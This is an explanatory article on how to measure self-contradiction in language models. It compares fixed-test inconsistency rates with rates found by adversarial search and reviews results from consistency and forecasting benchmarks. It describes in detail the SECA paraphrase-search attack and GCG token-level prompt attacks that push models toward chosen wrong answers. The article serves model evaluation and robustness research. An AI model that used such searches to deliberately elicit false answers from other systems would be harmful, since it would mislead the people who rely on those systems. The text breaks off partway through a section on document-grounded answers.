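# Typical and Searched Inconsistency in Language Models

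## What is the difference between a typical and a searched rate of inconsistency?

A language model's answers can be inconsistent with each other. A model may give different years for the opening of a canal when the question is reworded, or put the chance of an event at 60% and the chance of it not happening at 60% as well. Researchers measure inconsistency in two ways. To get a typical rate, they write a list of related questions in advance, ask the model all of them and count how often the answers disagree. To get a searched rate, they take a starting question and try one rewording after another, using the model's answers to decide what to try next, until they find an inconsistency or reach their limit on attempts. The searched rate is the share of starting questions for which they find one. A model can have a low typical rate and a high searched rate, because a search can succeed even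 when few rewordings produce an inconsistency.

### Consistency checks

Both figures need a way to recognise a clash without knowing the right answer. The tool for this is a consistency check: a set of related questions together with a rule that their true answers must obey. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, gave the idea a general form. Take questions x₁, …, xₙ that stand in some relation P, which a person can verify by reading them. The check is sound if P between the questions guarantees a relation Q between the true answers y₁, …, yₙ:

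P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Q(y₁, …, yₙ)

A model violates the check when P holds for the questions and Q fails for the model's answers. The true answers satisfy Q, whatever they are, so at least one of the model's answers is wrong. If a model dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1869 and then, when the question is reworded, to 1871, the inconsistency alone does not show which year is wrong, or whether both are. Passing the check does not show that the answers are true, since a model that gives the same wrong year twice also passes.

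Software engineers have worked this way for decades under the name metamorphic testing. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) recounts that Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed it in 1998. A tester who doesn't know the square of a long number still knows that the number and its negative must have the same square. The method is attractive mostly because it saves work, since one rule can test any number of question pairs and nobody has to write an answer key. Fluri and colleagues also wanted a way to test models that outperform people, for which no person could write the key.

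The simplest rule, paraphrase, is that two wordings of one question have the same answer. *SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for searching over rewordings, gives the example of solving 24 = 2p for p and asking which p makes 24 when doubled. Negation is nearly as simple. The chance that women will hold more than half of the US Senate in 2035 and the chance that they will hold half or less must add up to one. Monotonicity covers quantities that can move in only one direction. The men's 100-metre world record can only fall, so a model that predicts 9.5 seconds for 2032 and 9.6 for 2040 contradicts itself. For conditional probability, the chance of A multiplied by the chance of B given A must equal the chance of both. A model that puts A at 50% and B given A at 40% must therefore put the chance of both at 20%, and it breaks the rule if it answers 30%.

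It is harder to claim that one of the answers must be wrong when the answers are probabilities, because neither outcome of an event refutes a forecast of 40%. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) therefore apply the rule to the forecasts themselves. The rule must hold however the events turn out, and also for the probabilities of any forecaster who judges the uncertainty correctly. They also allow some tolerance. Forecasts for an event and its negation should add up to 100%, but hardly anyone would call 50% and 51% a contradiction. Their threshold for a violation is about 50% and 60%. Any count of violations among numerical answers depends on where the threshold is set.

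### Four quantities

Let q be a starting question from some test distribution, and let A(q) be the set of its admissible variants, which are all the rewordings or related questions for which the rule holds. Let v(q, x) = 1 if the model's answers to q and to the variant x violate the check, and 0 otherwise. "The inconsistency rate" may mean any of the following.

- The typical rate, T, is the average of v(q, x) over questions and over variants, where nobody looked at the model's answers when choosing the variants.
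- The any-of-n rate, U(n), is the share of questions for which at least one of n variants, again chosen without regard to the answers, gives a violation. In symbols it is the average over q of max[v(q, x₁), …, v(q, xₙ)].
- The searched rate, S(b), is the share of questions for which a search guided by the model's answers finds a violation within a budget b, counted in variants tried or calls to the model. It is the same average of a maximum, but over the variants that the search happens to visit.
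- The worst case, W, takes the maximum over the whole of A(q). With a yes-or-no rule it is the share of questions for which any violating variant exists. With a graded rule it is the size of the largest violation.

Suppose a model correctly answers 1869 when asked when the Suez Canal opened. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that the question has exactly 1,000 admissible rewordings and the model gives a different year on 20 of them. Its violation rate on this question is 2%. A test set with five random paraphrases would miss all 20 bad rewordings about nine times in ten. Suppose this one does, so the question contributes five clean checks to T and no violation to U(5).

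Now a guided search gets forty tries. It keeps the rewordings on which the model gave 1869 the least probability and rewords those again. On the thirty-first try the model answers 1871, so the question counts as a success in S(40). But on one of the nineteen bad rewordings that the search never reached, the model answers 1859, the year digging began. If we measure a violation by the gap in years, the search found a violation of 2 years, while the largest is 10 years.

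Extend the invention to 100 questions with five paraphrases each, and the totals might look like this:

| Quantity | Invented result | What a low figure supports |
|---|---|---|
| Typical rate, T | 10 of 500 checks, 2% | Most variants get a matching answer |
| Any-of-n rate, U(5) | 8 of 100 questions, 8% | Few questions have some clash among these five variants |
| Searched rate, S(40) | 45 of 100 questions, 45% | This search, with forty tries, seldom finds some clash |
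| Worst case, W | 70 of 100 questions, 70% | At zero, and only at zero: no variant clashes |

The developer of this model could truthfully report 98% agreement while a critic truthfully reported that it contradicts itself on 45% of questions. Neither could report the 70% figure, because nobody can check every admissible variant.

T concerns most variants, U(n) and S(b) concern whether a limited set contains a violating variant, and only W can support the claim that no violating variant exists. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) made the same distinction for image classifiers in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, where they proposed training for robustness to "most rather than to all" small changes in a picture. If the n variants come from the distribution that defines T, then on average T is no larger than U(n), and U(n) is no larger than W. S(b) is also no larger than W, but no theorem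 puts it above U(n). A search can get stuck among rewordings that the model handles well, so experiments are needed to determine whether guidance helps and by how much.

Published papers do not name the two rates consistently. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, surveyed the field and found no agreed definition of consistency; most studies score pairs of outputs and take a simple average. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, a benchmark of questions about chest X-rays, define their flip rate as the share of questions for which at least one paraphrase changes the answer. This is an any-of-n rate, with an n of about 3.5, but the heading of their results table is "per-paraphrase flip rates", which would be a typical rate.

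The choice of measure matters a lot when reporting how often a model contradicts itself. Suppose a model answers an original question and five paraphrases, and one paraphrase gets a different answer from the rest. Then one paraphrase in five has flipped, 5 of the 15 possible pairs disagree, and an any-of-n measure counts the question as failed. The choice may be harmless for ranking models. On a 500-question subset, Sadanandan and Behzadan found that their flip rate and a pairwise rate correlated at 0.94 and put the models in the same order.

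"Worst" is also ambiguous. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) took the lowest score over eleven fixed phrasings of each request. For Llama-2-70B-chat, now an old model, the average score was 29.18 and the worst-phrasing score was 9.38. A twelfth phrasing could have lowered the worst-phrasing score further, so it belongs with U(n), not W.

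In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report average accuracy over paraphrases separately from the share of paraphrase sets that contain any disagreement, for thirteen models ranging from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-4.1. Rewording typically changed average accuracy by 0 to 5 percentage points, while up to 47% of the sets contained conflicting answers.

Much newer models show a similar gap between being right on one try and being right on every try. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave eighteen models easy questions, and the best five were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When a model had to be right on all sixteen tries, four on each of four closely related prompts, those five averaged 85.8%. These figures measure correctness, which is stricter than agreement. The team kept a prompt variant only if at least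 one model on a separate panel had failed it, so the prompts are not a random sample and the test is harder than a typical one. However, the team did not search for prompts that made the tested model fail.

### Why a search bounds the worst case only from below

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018), a paper on image classifiers, defines the adversarial risk L as the average, over test images, of the largest error that any permitted small change to the image can cause. Researchers cannot compute that maximum directly, so they run an attack, a search procedure that returns one changed image, and record the error on that image. The average of these errors is L̂. Because the returned image is one of the permitted ones, its error cannot exceed the maximum, so L̂ cannot exceed L. Any gap between the two therefore makes the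 model look better than it is, whereas an ordinary test average may be higher or lower than the true average.

The shortfall can be large. Uesato and colleagues re-examined a defence called PixelDefend, which had kept 75% accuracy under its original evaluation, and a stronger search cut that to below 10%. Another defence they re-examined fell from 75% to zero.

The same argument applies to questions, since S(b) is a maximum over part of A(q) and W is a maximum over all of it. A search can miss admissible variants for two reasons. First, it may be unable to reach some of them at all. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) treats this case for images, where researchers search a smaller region than the one that matters. In SECA, a second language model, the proposer, writes the candidate rewordings, so the search can't find a phrasing that the proposer would never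 write. Second, the search may overlook variants that it could have reached. The number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length, and Liang and colleagues expect the harmful rewordings to be rare on questions that strong models usually get right.

Fluri and colleagues point out that a single counterexample establishes inconsistency, but failing to find one does not show that none exists. A searched rate of 45% means that at least 45% of the questions have a violating variant. A low rate, such as 3%, is hard to interpret without knowing how thorough the search was, because the rate can rise with the search budget.

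"At least" holds only if every violation counted is real. An equivalence checker, which can be a person or a model, has to decide whether each rewording still means the same as the original. Without one, a search could change 24 = 2p to 24 = 3p, which looks almost identical but has a different answer. Resampling noise, the differences between a model's answers to the identical prompt, can also be mistaken for a real violation. Models usually pick their words partly at random, and switching that off does not completely remove the noise. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation mainly to changing server load, which alters how many requests the machine processes together and therefore how it rounds numbers.

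A search is more affected by noise than a fixed test because it makes many attempts and keeps the ones that clash. Researchers usually control for this by repeating the same question. When Fluri and colleagues did so with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations they had found among paraphrases. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that score a robot's progress from images. The scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09 over repeated calls and 0.52 over paraphrases.

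How far the searched rate exceeds the typical rate in actual models, once false finds are excluded, is an empirical question. Another question is how either rate relates to belief. The invented model answers 1869 on 980 of 1,000 rewordings, but thirty-one tries are enough to get the answer 1871. Whether it believes that the canal opened in 1869 depends on which of those facts is relevant to belief, and theories of belief differ on that.

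## How consistent are models on fixed test sets?

On fixed test sets, recent models violate about 3% of the consistency checks in some tests and more than half in others. Even the same model can have a rate near either extreme, depending on the test, so each rate below comes with a description of how the team measured it.

### Facts and paraphrases

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) reported an early large test of consistency, using models that fill in a blank in a sentence. Its dataset, ParaRel, has 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as the one between a television series and the network that first showed it. A model had to complete both "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on", choosing from a list of plausible answers. The team then compared the model's two answers for every pair of patterns,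 so a fact with n patterns gave n(n − 1)/2 comparisons.

BERT-large, the most consistent of the seven models, gave matching answers on 61.1% of pairs, and ALBERT-base, the least consistent, on 49.8%, so typical rates of inconsistency were between 39% and 50%. BERT-large answered 48.1% of facts correctly with one standard pattern, but only 29.5% correctly with every pattern. It was also more consistent about facts it seemed to have learned. When at least one pattern had produced the right answer, 65.2% of pairs matched, compared with 48.1% when none had. A baseline that always gave the most common answer for each relation was perfectly consistent but right only 23.1% of the time.

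Later chat models know far more, but they still answer less accurately when questions are reworded. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) gave two small models about 600 school science questions and one paraphrase of each. Accuracy was 6 to 10 percentage points lower on the paraphrases. The paraphrases affected more answers than this drop suggests, because they also turned some wrong answers into right ones, which offset part of the loss. Some of the paraphrases also changed the question's meaning.

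### Forecasts

Paleka and colleagues automatically built test sets for forecasting. They started with questions from two forecasting platforms, Metaculus and Manifold, and questions a language model had written from news articles. GPT-4o then combined these questions, for example by turning P and Q into "P and Q" and "P or Q". Random pairing would have combined unrelated questions, such as SpaceX's value in 2030 given Sri Lanka's rice harvest in 2040. To avoid this, a model scored 2,000 candidate combinations for relevance, and the team kept the top 200 for each check. Another model call removed sets in which the intended relation did not hold. The forecaster under test then answered each question separately.

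To score ten different rules on one scale, they calculated how much money a trader could make from the inconsistency. Suppose a forecaster gives an event probability a and its negation probability b. The trader replaces these with p and 1 − p, which do add up to one. Under the payment rule that the team chose, a logarithmic one with a stake of $1, the trader gains 2 ln p − ln[a(1 − b)] if the event happens and 2 ln(1 − p) − ln[(1 − a)b] if it does not. Choosing p to make the two gains equal guarantees a profit of

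−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

For forecasts of 50% and 60%, p is about 45% and the profit is about one cent, the threshold for a violation. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but they yield nearly six cents because a consistent forecast would have to more than triple the 1%.

OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of 2024, violated 52% of negation checks and 53% of paraphrase checks on the news questions.

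*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) tests fifteen much newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model saw a stock's returns over the past 60 trading days and gave probabilities for 14 overlapping events the next day, such as a return in a certain range, each in a fresh session. Andrews and Sarkar also measured the profit that a trader could guarantee, but they searched over all combinations of bets on the 14 events. The profit per dollar staked also equals the smallest change that would make the forecasts coherent, measured by the probability that has to move the most.

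The shift was 0.2 percentage points for the most coherent model, the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, and about 20 points for the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied far less. The models' mean squared forecasting errors were all between 0.197 and 0.216, though the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

### New evidence and bets

A forecaster should also revise its probabilities correctly when it learns something. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, tested this with records from a diabetes dataset. They showed a model part of a record, X, asked it to answer T or F for diabetic or not, and took the probability it gave to T as its prior, p₁. They then revealed the remaining measurements, E, and read off a new probability in the same way. Separately they obtained the model's estimates of how likely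 those measurements were with diabetes, L₁, and without it, L₀. By Bayes' theorem the new probability should have been

p₁L₁ / [p₁L₁ + (1 − p₁)L₀].

The calculated posterior is correct only relative to the model's own estimates, so the test measures consistency. Pal and colleagues report that the two posteriors differed by up to 30% on average. They also report mean squared differences from 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, equivalent to root-mean-square differences of about 24 and 50 percentage points. If an average difference of 30 points and a root-mean-square difference of 50 describe the same model, most of its differences must have been close to either 0 or 100 points. For six of the seven models, the model's directly stated posterior predicted the diagnosis worse than either the calculated posterior or the prior.

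The same team had the models bet on open Metaculus questions. Each model saw the market's probability and had to bet yes or no. It should have bet yes if its own probability was higher than the market's, and no if it was lower. No model did this more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against their own probabilities more than half the time. Most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin, so they were able to do the arithmetic. The directions of the models' bets also correlated at 85% to 90% under two different payoff rules, so the bets were consistent with each other even though they often contradicted the stated probabilities.

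These results need updating in two ways. First, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), which also compares what models say with what they choose, reports that stated probabilities measure belief relatively well, especially for highly capable models. Second, the diabetes test allowed only a one-letter answer, with no room for reasoning. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) compared recent open models with their reasoning mode off and on. With reasoning off, the models drifted far from Bayes' theorem after a few pieces of evidence. Turning it on brought them close to the exact posterior in a task with a known formula, and in a game of twenty questions Gemma 4 31B then stayed mostly consistent with its own estimates for up to ten answers.

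### "True" and "false"

Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, compared errors of negation with errors of paraphrase on the same material. They invented 24 small worlds, each with exactly two possible outcomes, such as a box holding a token that is either red or blue. The model is assigned the role of a group member. It receives a claim, its own current probability for the claim and the probabilities of four other members, and it gives a new probability. In the complementary version, "red" becomes "blue" and every probability p in the request becomes 1 − p. The information is the same, so the answers to the original and complementary versions should add up to one. In the paraphrased version, only the wording of the claim changes.

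The complement error was two to ten times as large as the paraphrase error for all three models, with and without evidence about the token. The complementary request also changes five numbers, so this does not quite show that negation is harder than paraphrase in general. The models are small, with three to four billion parameters each, and the result may not hold for leading models.

Half of the requests included a record that gave the outcome. Even then, Qwen3-4B's answers failed to add up to one in 73 of 288 pairs. Its error averaged 0.17 over all the pairs, but that figure describes neither the pairs that failed, where the error averaged roughly 0.67, nor the rest, where the model was perfectly consistent. Resampling noise does not explain the failures, because when Imel and Qi repeated each of these requests 80 times on a subset of the worlds, Qwen gave the same number every time.

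Averages can also hide errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel. On 48 real claims from fact-checkers, the sum of Qwen's paired answers exceeded one by 0.19 on average. For the claims that the fact-checkers had refuted, the average excess was only 0.02, but the average size of the error, ignoring its direction, was 0.29.

### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues used models' answers to choose the questions for Humanity's First Exam, unlike the builders of most test sets described so far. They wrote starting prompts on elementary skills, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They kept a prompt only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four tries. They then wrote four variants of each prompt by renaming things, reordering clauses or changing the picture, and kept a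 variant only if at least one model on a panel of seven failed it. They managed this for 315 of the 321 starting prompts.

Next they removed every family where fewer than three out of four people could solve the starting prompt, and every family with ambiguous prompts or a wrong answer key. Finally they cut one variant from each remaining family, choosing a redundant one that was easy for models if no variant had a flaw. This left 136 families of four prompts each. People solved the starting prompts 90.8% of the time.

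Each of the eighteen models answered every prompt six times. If c of the six answers were right, the chance that four of them drawn at random would all be right is C(c, 4)/C(6, 4). The score for a family is the product of this chance over its four prompts. This score is severe, because one wrong answer among a prompt's six cuts it to a third. The last column below is the single-try accuracy raised to the sixteenth power, which is what the family score would be if every try at every prompt failed independently with the same probability.

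| Model | Right on a single try | Right on the whole family | Whole family if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

The family scores are far above the last column because a model's failures are concentrated on particular prompts. Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall from 100% to prompts a model failed all six times, and the other half to prompts it sometimes got right. So a good part of what looks like sensitivity to the variant is variation between runs. A failed family also doesn't always contain a contradiction, because the variants can have different right answers, in which case no consistency rule connects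 them.

Images account for much of the difficulty. The top nine models succeeded on 83% to 97% of text-only families and 64% to 89% of families with images. Some failures are refusals, and counting refusals as correct would raise Claude Opus 5.5's score from 63.0% to 67.4%.

Each prompt was included only if some model had failed it, so the set is partly adversarial even though it is fixed. Sixteen of the eighteen models in the table came out after the team had finished collecting prompts, so the selection was not aimed at them, but it still seems to have made the set harder for them. In 83 of the 122 families where at least two models failed, one prompt accounted for at least half of the failures. In one spatial reasoning family, fifteen of the eighteen models failed the same prompt, with 78 failures in 108 tries, while the other three prompts together produced 11 failures. Models often fail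 the same prompts, so choosing prompts that one group of models fails also makes the set harder for the next group.

### Why one model has several typical rates

Some of the variation comes from decisions unrelated to the model, which stays the same within each row of this table.

| What changes | Model | One result | Another result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between the questions | o1-mini | 18% of checks that one event implies another | 66% of conditional-probability checks | Paleka and colleagues |
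| Where the questions come from | o1-mini | 30% of three-event conditional checks, platform questions | 54% of the same checks, news questions | Paleka and colleagues |
| Prompts and tries per item | Gemini 4 Carbon | 4.4% of single tries fail | 19.5% of families fail | Kelly and colleagues |
| Threshold for a violation | GPT-OSS-120B | 48 of 100 sets of forecasts need a shift of 0.1 points or more | 6 of 100 need a shift of 1 point or more | Andrews and Sarkar |

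Some relations are easier to satisfy than others. If P implies Q, then P must not be more probable than Q, and two carelessly made forecasts can meet that condition by luck. Paraphrase and negation require a match within a narrow tolerance, although a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes both. A model that satisfies one relation also may not satisfy another. When Paleka and colleagues corrected GPT-4o-mini's forecasts by trading each one against the forecast for its negation, the forecasts became more consistent on negation, but they did not reliably improve on other consistency checks and were no more accurate.

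Consistency depends on the language of the questions as well as their subject. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) used machine translation to extend ParaRel to 45 more languages, and the models tested were considerably less consistent in these languages than in English.

If the score depends on the whole set of questions, adding questions can reveal more inconsistency but never less. In Andrews and Sarkar's two-stock test, adding questions about both stocks together to the questions about each one raised the necessary shift by 0.24 points, more than the total shift of 0.2 points in the one-stock test.

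Whether a model can see its earlier answers also has a large effect on its consistency. Filbry and colleagues tested three models on 30 scenarios built from forecasting questions. When each question came in a separate chat, nearly every combination of model and rule produced violations in more than half of the scenarios. When the questions came in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced violations in 10% of the scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one of the 30. Andrews and Sarkar likewise found that GPT-OSS-120B became almost perfectly coherent when it gave all 14 probabilities in one reply. A model that can see its earlier numbers can adjust the next one to fit, so a low violation rate within one conversation is weak evidence of consistency across separate ones. Separate conversations are closer to how different users encounter a model, and *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) proposes consistency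 across contexts as a measure of a model's credibility.

Even in separate sessions, irrelevant text in the prompt can make forecasts less coherent. Andrews and Sarkar added remarks such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" to their prompts, and some of the remarks made the forecasts about ten times as incoherent.

### The trend across generations

Models have probably become more consistent, but the evidence comes from different tests and can't be plotted as a single curve. The clearest early result comes from *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024), a controlled comparison of versions of the small model RoBERTa trained on one million to about 30 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Accuracy and consistency under paraphrase both rose with each increase in training text.

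Among current models, newer versions often do better on the same set. Claude Fable went from 49.7% of families in Humanity's First Exam to 73.7% between versions 5.1 and 5.2, and GPT Astra from 83.4% to 92.4% between versions 6 and 6.2. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that frontier models rarely contradicted themselves when asked the same question several times, on questions where neither ambiguity nor indifference could excuse a change of answer. Models that researchers had trained further on a narrow task often did contradict themselves, which suggests that later training can make a model less consistent.

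Progress is uneven, though. GPT-OSS-120B, an older model from August 2025, gave more coherent stock forecasts than Claude Fable 5 or any of the GPT-5.6 models. Kelly and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Rabanser and colleagues in which AI agents' consistency from run to run improved more slowly than their accuracy. The amount of reasoning can matter more than the version. On Humanity's First Exam, Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 35.3% of families at low effort and 67.6% at maximum effort, a larger difference than between the two versions of Claude Fable.

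## How does a search over paraphrases find contradictions?

SECA, a search method that Liang and colleagues presented in 2025, starts with a question that a model answers correctly and looks for a rewording that the model answers incorrectly. They also asked the models each original question many times and measured how often the answers were wrong. Comparing this error rate with the rate found by the search shows how much of the latter is due to the rewording.

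### The search as an optimisation problem

Liang and colleagues took the idea from attacks on image classifiers, which make small changes to pictures. Attackers can keep these changes small by limiting how far each pixel may change. Questions have no such simple limit, because changing one character can change the answer, while a good paraphrase may share few words with the original. SECA therefore requires a paraphrase to have the same meaning as the original, while many earlier methods required only similarity.

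Let x₀ be the original question, x a rewording and y* a wrong answer chosen in advance. The search tries to solve this problem:

maximise log P(y* | x), subject to E(x, x₀) = 1 and x ∈ F.

P(y* | x) is the probability that the target model gives y* in response to x. E(x, x₀) is 1 if the equivalence checker classifies the two questions as having the same meaning, and 0 otherwise. F is the set of naturally worded questions. For answers of several tokens, the logarithm turns the product of the token probabilities into a sum, and it doesn't change which rewording is best.

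In SECA the questions are multiple-choice, and y* is the wrong option to which the target model already assigns the highest probability. The prompt ends with "The correct answer is option:", so the next token should be a letter, and the search can track gradual progress through the probability of each letter. If a rewording raises the probability of a wrong option from 0.5% to 4%, the model still nearly always answers correctly, and a tester who looked only at its answers would probably miss the change. The search detects the eightfold increase and tries similar rewordings.

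The equivalence checker is a language model that applies five conditions: the two questions must entail each other, and the new one must add no information, leave out nothing essential, keep the meaning and have the same correct answer. If any condition fails, E is 0. Liang and colleagues also show the checker the correct answer to make the check easier. They treat natural wording more loosely and assume that whatever the proposer writes belongs to F, since language models learn to write from human text.

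### The SECA algorithm

The search keeps a list of three questions, which at the start are three copies of the original. Each round then has four steps.

1. The proposer, GPT-4.1-Nano, writes three rewordings of each question on the list, nine in all. Its instructions vary at random ("craft a nuanced restatement", "devise a clever rephrasing"), because otherwise it tends to repeat itself.
2. The target model reads each rewording, and the search records the probability of y*. It discards every rewording that does not beat the best question found so far.
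3. The equivalence checker, GPT-4.1-Mini, compares each remaining rewording with the original question and rejects those that differ in meaning.
4. The accepted rewordings join the old list, and the three questions with the highest probability of y* form the list for the next round.

The table shows a first round of the search on the question about 24 = 2p, with invented probabilities. The options are 4, 8, 12 and 24, and the chosen wrong answer is 8. The table includes four of the nine rewordings. The other five scored below the original.

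| Question | Probability of "8" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| What is the value of p in 24 = 2p? (original) | 0.5% | Stays on the list for now |
| Which value of p satisfies 24 = 2p? | 0.3% | Discarded without a check |
| Twice a certain number p equals 24. What is p? | 1.2% | Checker accepts it |
| If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p? | 4% | Checker accepts it; new best |
| If p is twice 24, what is p? | 9% | Checker rejects it, because p is now 48 |

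The next list consists of the "doubling" question, the "twice a certain number" question and one copy of the original. In the second round, the proposer rewords all three, and a rewording must beat 4% to be kept.

To save money, Liang and colleagues chose a cheap model for the proposer, which the search calls constantly, and used the more expensive checker only on the few rewordings that had already raised the score. The checker compares each rewording with the original question, not with the rewording it came from, because small shifts in meaning could otherwise add up over the rounds. In one of their examples, a question about the wild progenitor of maize became, a few steps later, one about the "most significant progenitor of contemporary maize".

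The search replaces its best question only when it finds one that scores higher, so the best score never falls. However, it also discards any rewording that scores slightly worse, even if rewording that one again would have produced the best question.

The search stops when the score passes a threshold or after 30 rounds. Liang and colleagues set the threshold to 1.0, which neither a probability nor its logarithm can exceed, so their searches presumably ran all 30 rounds. A search of that length can try up to 270 rewordings of a question. One search took about two minutes.

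### Why an error counts as an inconsistency

The search looks for wrong answers, but a wrong answer is not always a contradiction, because a model can give the same wrong answer to every wording. To rule this out, Liang and colleagues took questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and kept only those for which all seven of their target models gave the correct option the highest probability. This left 347 questions in 16 subjects. Because each model's most probable answer to the original wording is correct, a wrong answer to an equivalent wording contradicts it and violates the paraphrase check.

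The filter also excludes questions that a model gets wrong, and models may well contradict themselves more often on those. Elazar and colleagues found that the older models they tested were less consistent about facts the models did not seem to have learned. The search also targets only one of the three wrong options, so it may miss a wording that would have made the model choose another.

### The baseline with the original wording

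Liang and colleagues had the target models pick their words at random according to their probabilities, so a model that prefers the right answer can still give a wrong one. If a wrong option has a 2.3% chance, the model will choose it at least once in thirty tries about half the time (1 − 0.977³⁰ ≈ 0.5). If the team had tried only the searched wordings thirty times each, it could not have known how many of the errors came from the wording.

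So they tried the original wording thirty times as well. A try counted as a success for the search if the model chose a wrong option and then gave an explanation that GPT-4.1, as judge, found false or unfaithful to the question. In the "doubling" example, one model chose 8 and explained that 24/2 = 12/2 = 6/1 = 8.

On subsets of 218 questions, at least one of thirty tries succeeded for the following shares of questions:

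- Llama-3-3B: 48.2% with the original wording and 80.3% with the searched wording
- Llama-3-8B: 63.5% and 81.2%
- Qwen-2.5-7B: 10.2% and 36.9%

Llama-3-8B had the highest searched figure of the three, but the search added only 18 percentage points to what repetition alone produced. For Qwen-2.5-7B, it added 27 points to a much lower baseline. In mathematics, the search did not help against Llama-3-8B. The original wordings produced an error within thirty tries on 73% of questions, and the searched wordings did so on 70%.

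Liang and colleagues also report single-try rates for each subject on the full set. The table below shows these rates averaged over the sixteen subjects, weighted equally.

| Target model | Original, one try | Original, thirty tries | Searched, one try | Searched, thirty tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 7% | 56% | 29% | 83% |
| Llama-3-3B | 4% | 47% | 23% | 81% |
| Llama-2-13B | under 1% | 11% | 6% | 47% |
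| GPT-4.1-Nano | under 1% | 5% | 25% | 35% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | under 1% | 7% | 17% | 33% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | under 1% | 2% | 13% | 28% |
| GPT-4o-Mini | under 1% | 1% | 18% | 28% |

GPT-4o-Mini has one of the lowest searched rates, but it is probably the best evidence in the table that wording matters. It almost never failed on the original wordings, even in thirty tries. With the searched wordings, it failed on 18% of single tries, and it failed at least once in thirty tries on 28% of questions. On the questions where the search worked, it must therefore have answered wrongly about two times in three, so its most common answer had often changed. For Llama-2-13B, the single-try rate is 6% and the thirty-try rate is 47%, so most of the search's successes must come from wordings that the model still usually answered correctly.

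For GPT-4o-Mini, the search raised the wrong option's log-probability by about 8 on average, a factor of a few thousand, from a very low starting probability. For Llama-3-3B, the average factor was about seven. The wordings the search found were mostly longer than the originals and used a more varied vocabulary, which Liang and colleagues think may obscure the question's meaning.

For most models, the search gained least on questions that mainly require recall, such as international law questions, and more on questions that require reasoning. For Qwen-2.5-14B, it succeeded within thirty tries on 52% of mathematics questions and 5% of law questions.

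### Why changing single tokens breaks the meaning

SECA's proposer rewrites whole questions. An older family of methods changes a prompt one token at a time and keeps the changes that make a chosen answer more likely. That criterion doesn't measure whether the meaning has changed, and nearly all strings that differ from a question by a few tokens are gibberish or different questions. Without another constraint, the search will therefore usually produce one of these instead of a paraphrase.

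Liang and colleagues ran one such method, GCG, against three of the models they tested. Between 96% and 98% of its prompts failed the equivalence check. It also produced errors less often than the original wording, at a rate of 6.3% against 48.2% for Llama-3-3B, because the meaningless text it inserted made the chosen wrong answer less likely and the search never brought that likelihood back up to its starting level. SECA's prompts had an equivalence error of zero, but this is weak evidence that they were equivalent, since the same checker had already filtered them.

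Requiring a minimum similarity score only partly prevents a search from changing a question's meaning. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) tested a token-level method that could replace words only with others that fit the context, and only while the new question's similarity to the original stayed above a threshold. With thresholds from 0.75 to 0.90, the method appeared to succeed on every question for two small models, but a stricter test of meaning rejected 85% to 100% of those successes. Even at a threshold of 0.99, the test rejected 60% for one model and 67% for the other.

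In one example, a small change in wording turned a question about the total number of shares of common stock on a certain date into one about the "total number per share". Llama-3.1-8B replied that it was unable to answer, which is a fair reply to the reworded question.

### Answers from supplied documents

The main experiment by Sharma and colleagues, from August 2026, uses a different task, in which the model must answer a question based on passages supplied with it, as in many applications. The search may reword the question but not the passages, so a change in the answer cannot come from a change in the evidence.

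Their equivalence test requires entailment in both directions:

Eq(q, q′) = Entail(q ⇒ q′) ∧ Entail(q′ ⇒ q).

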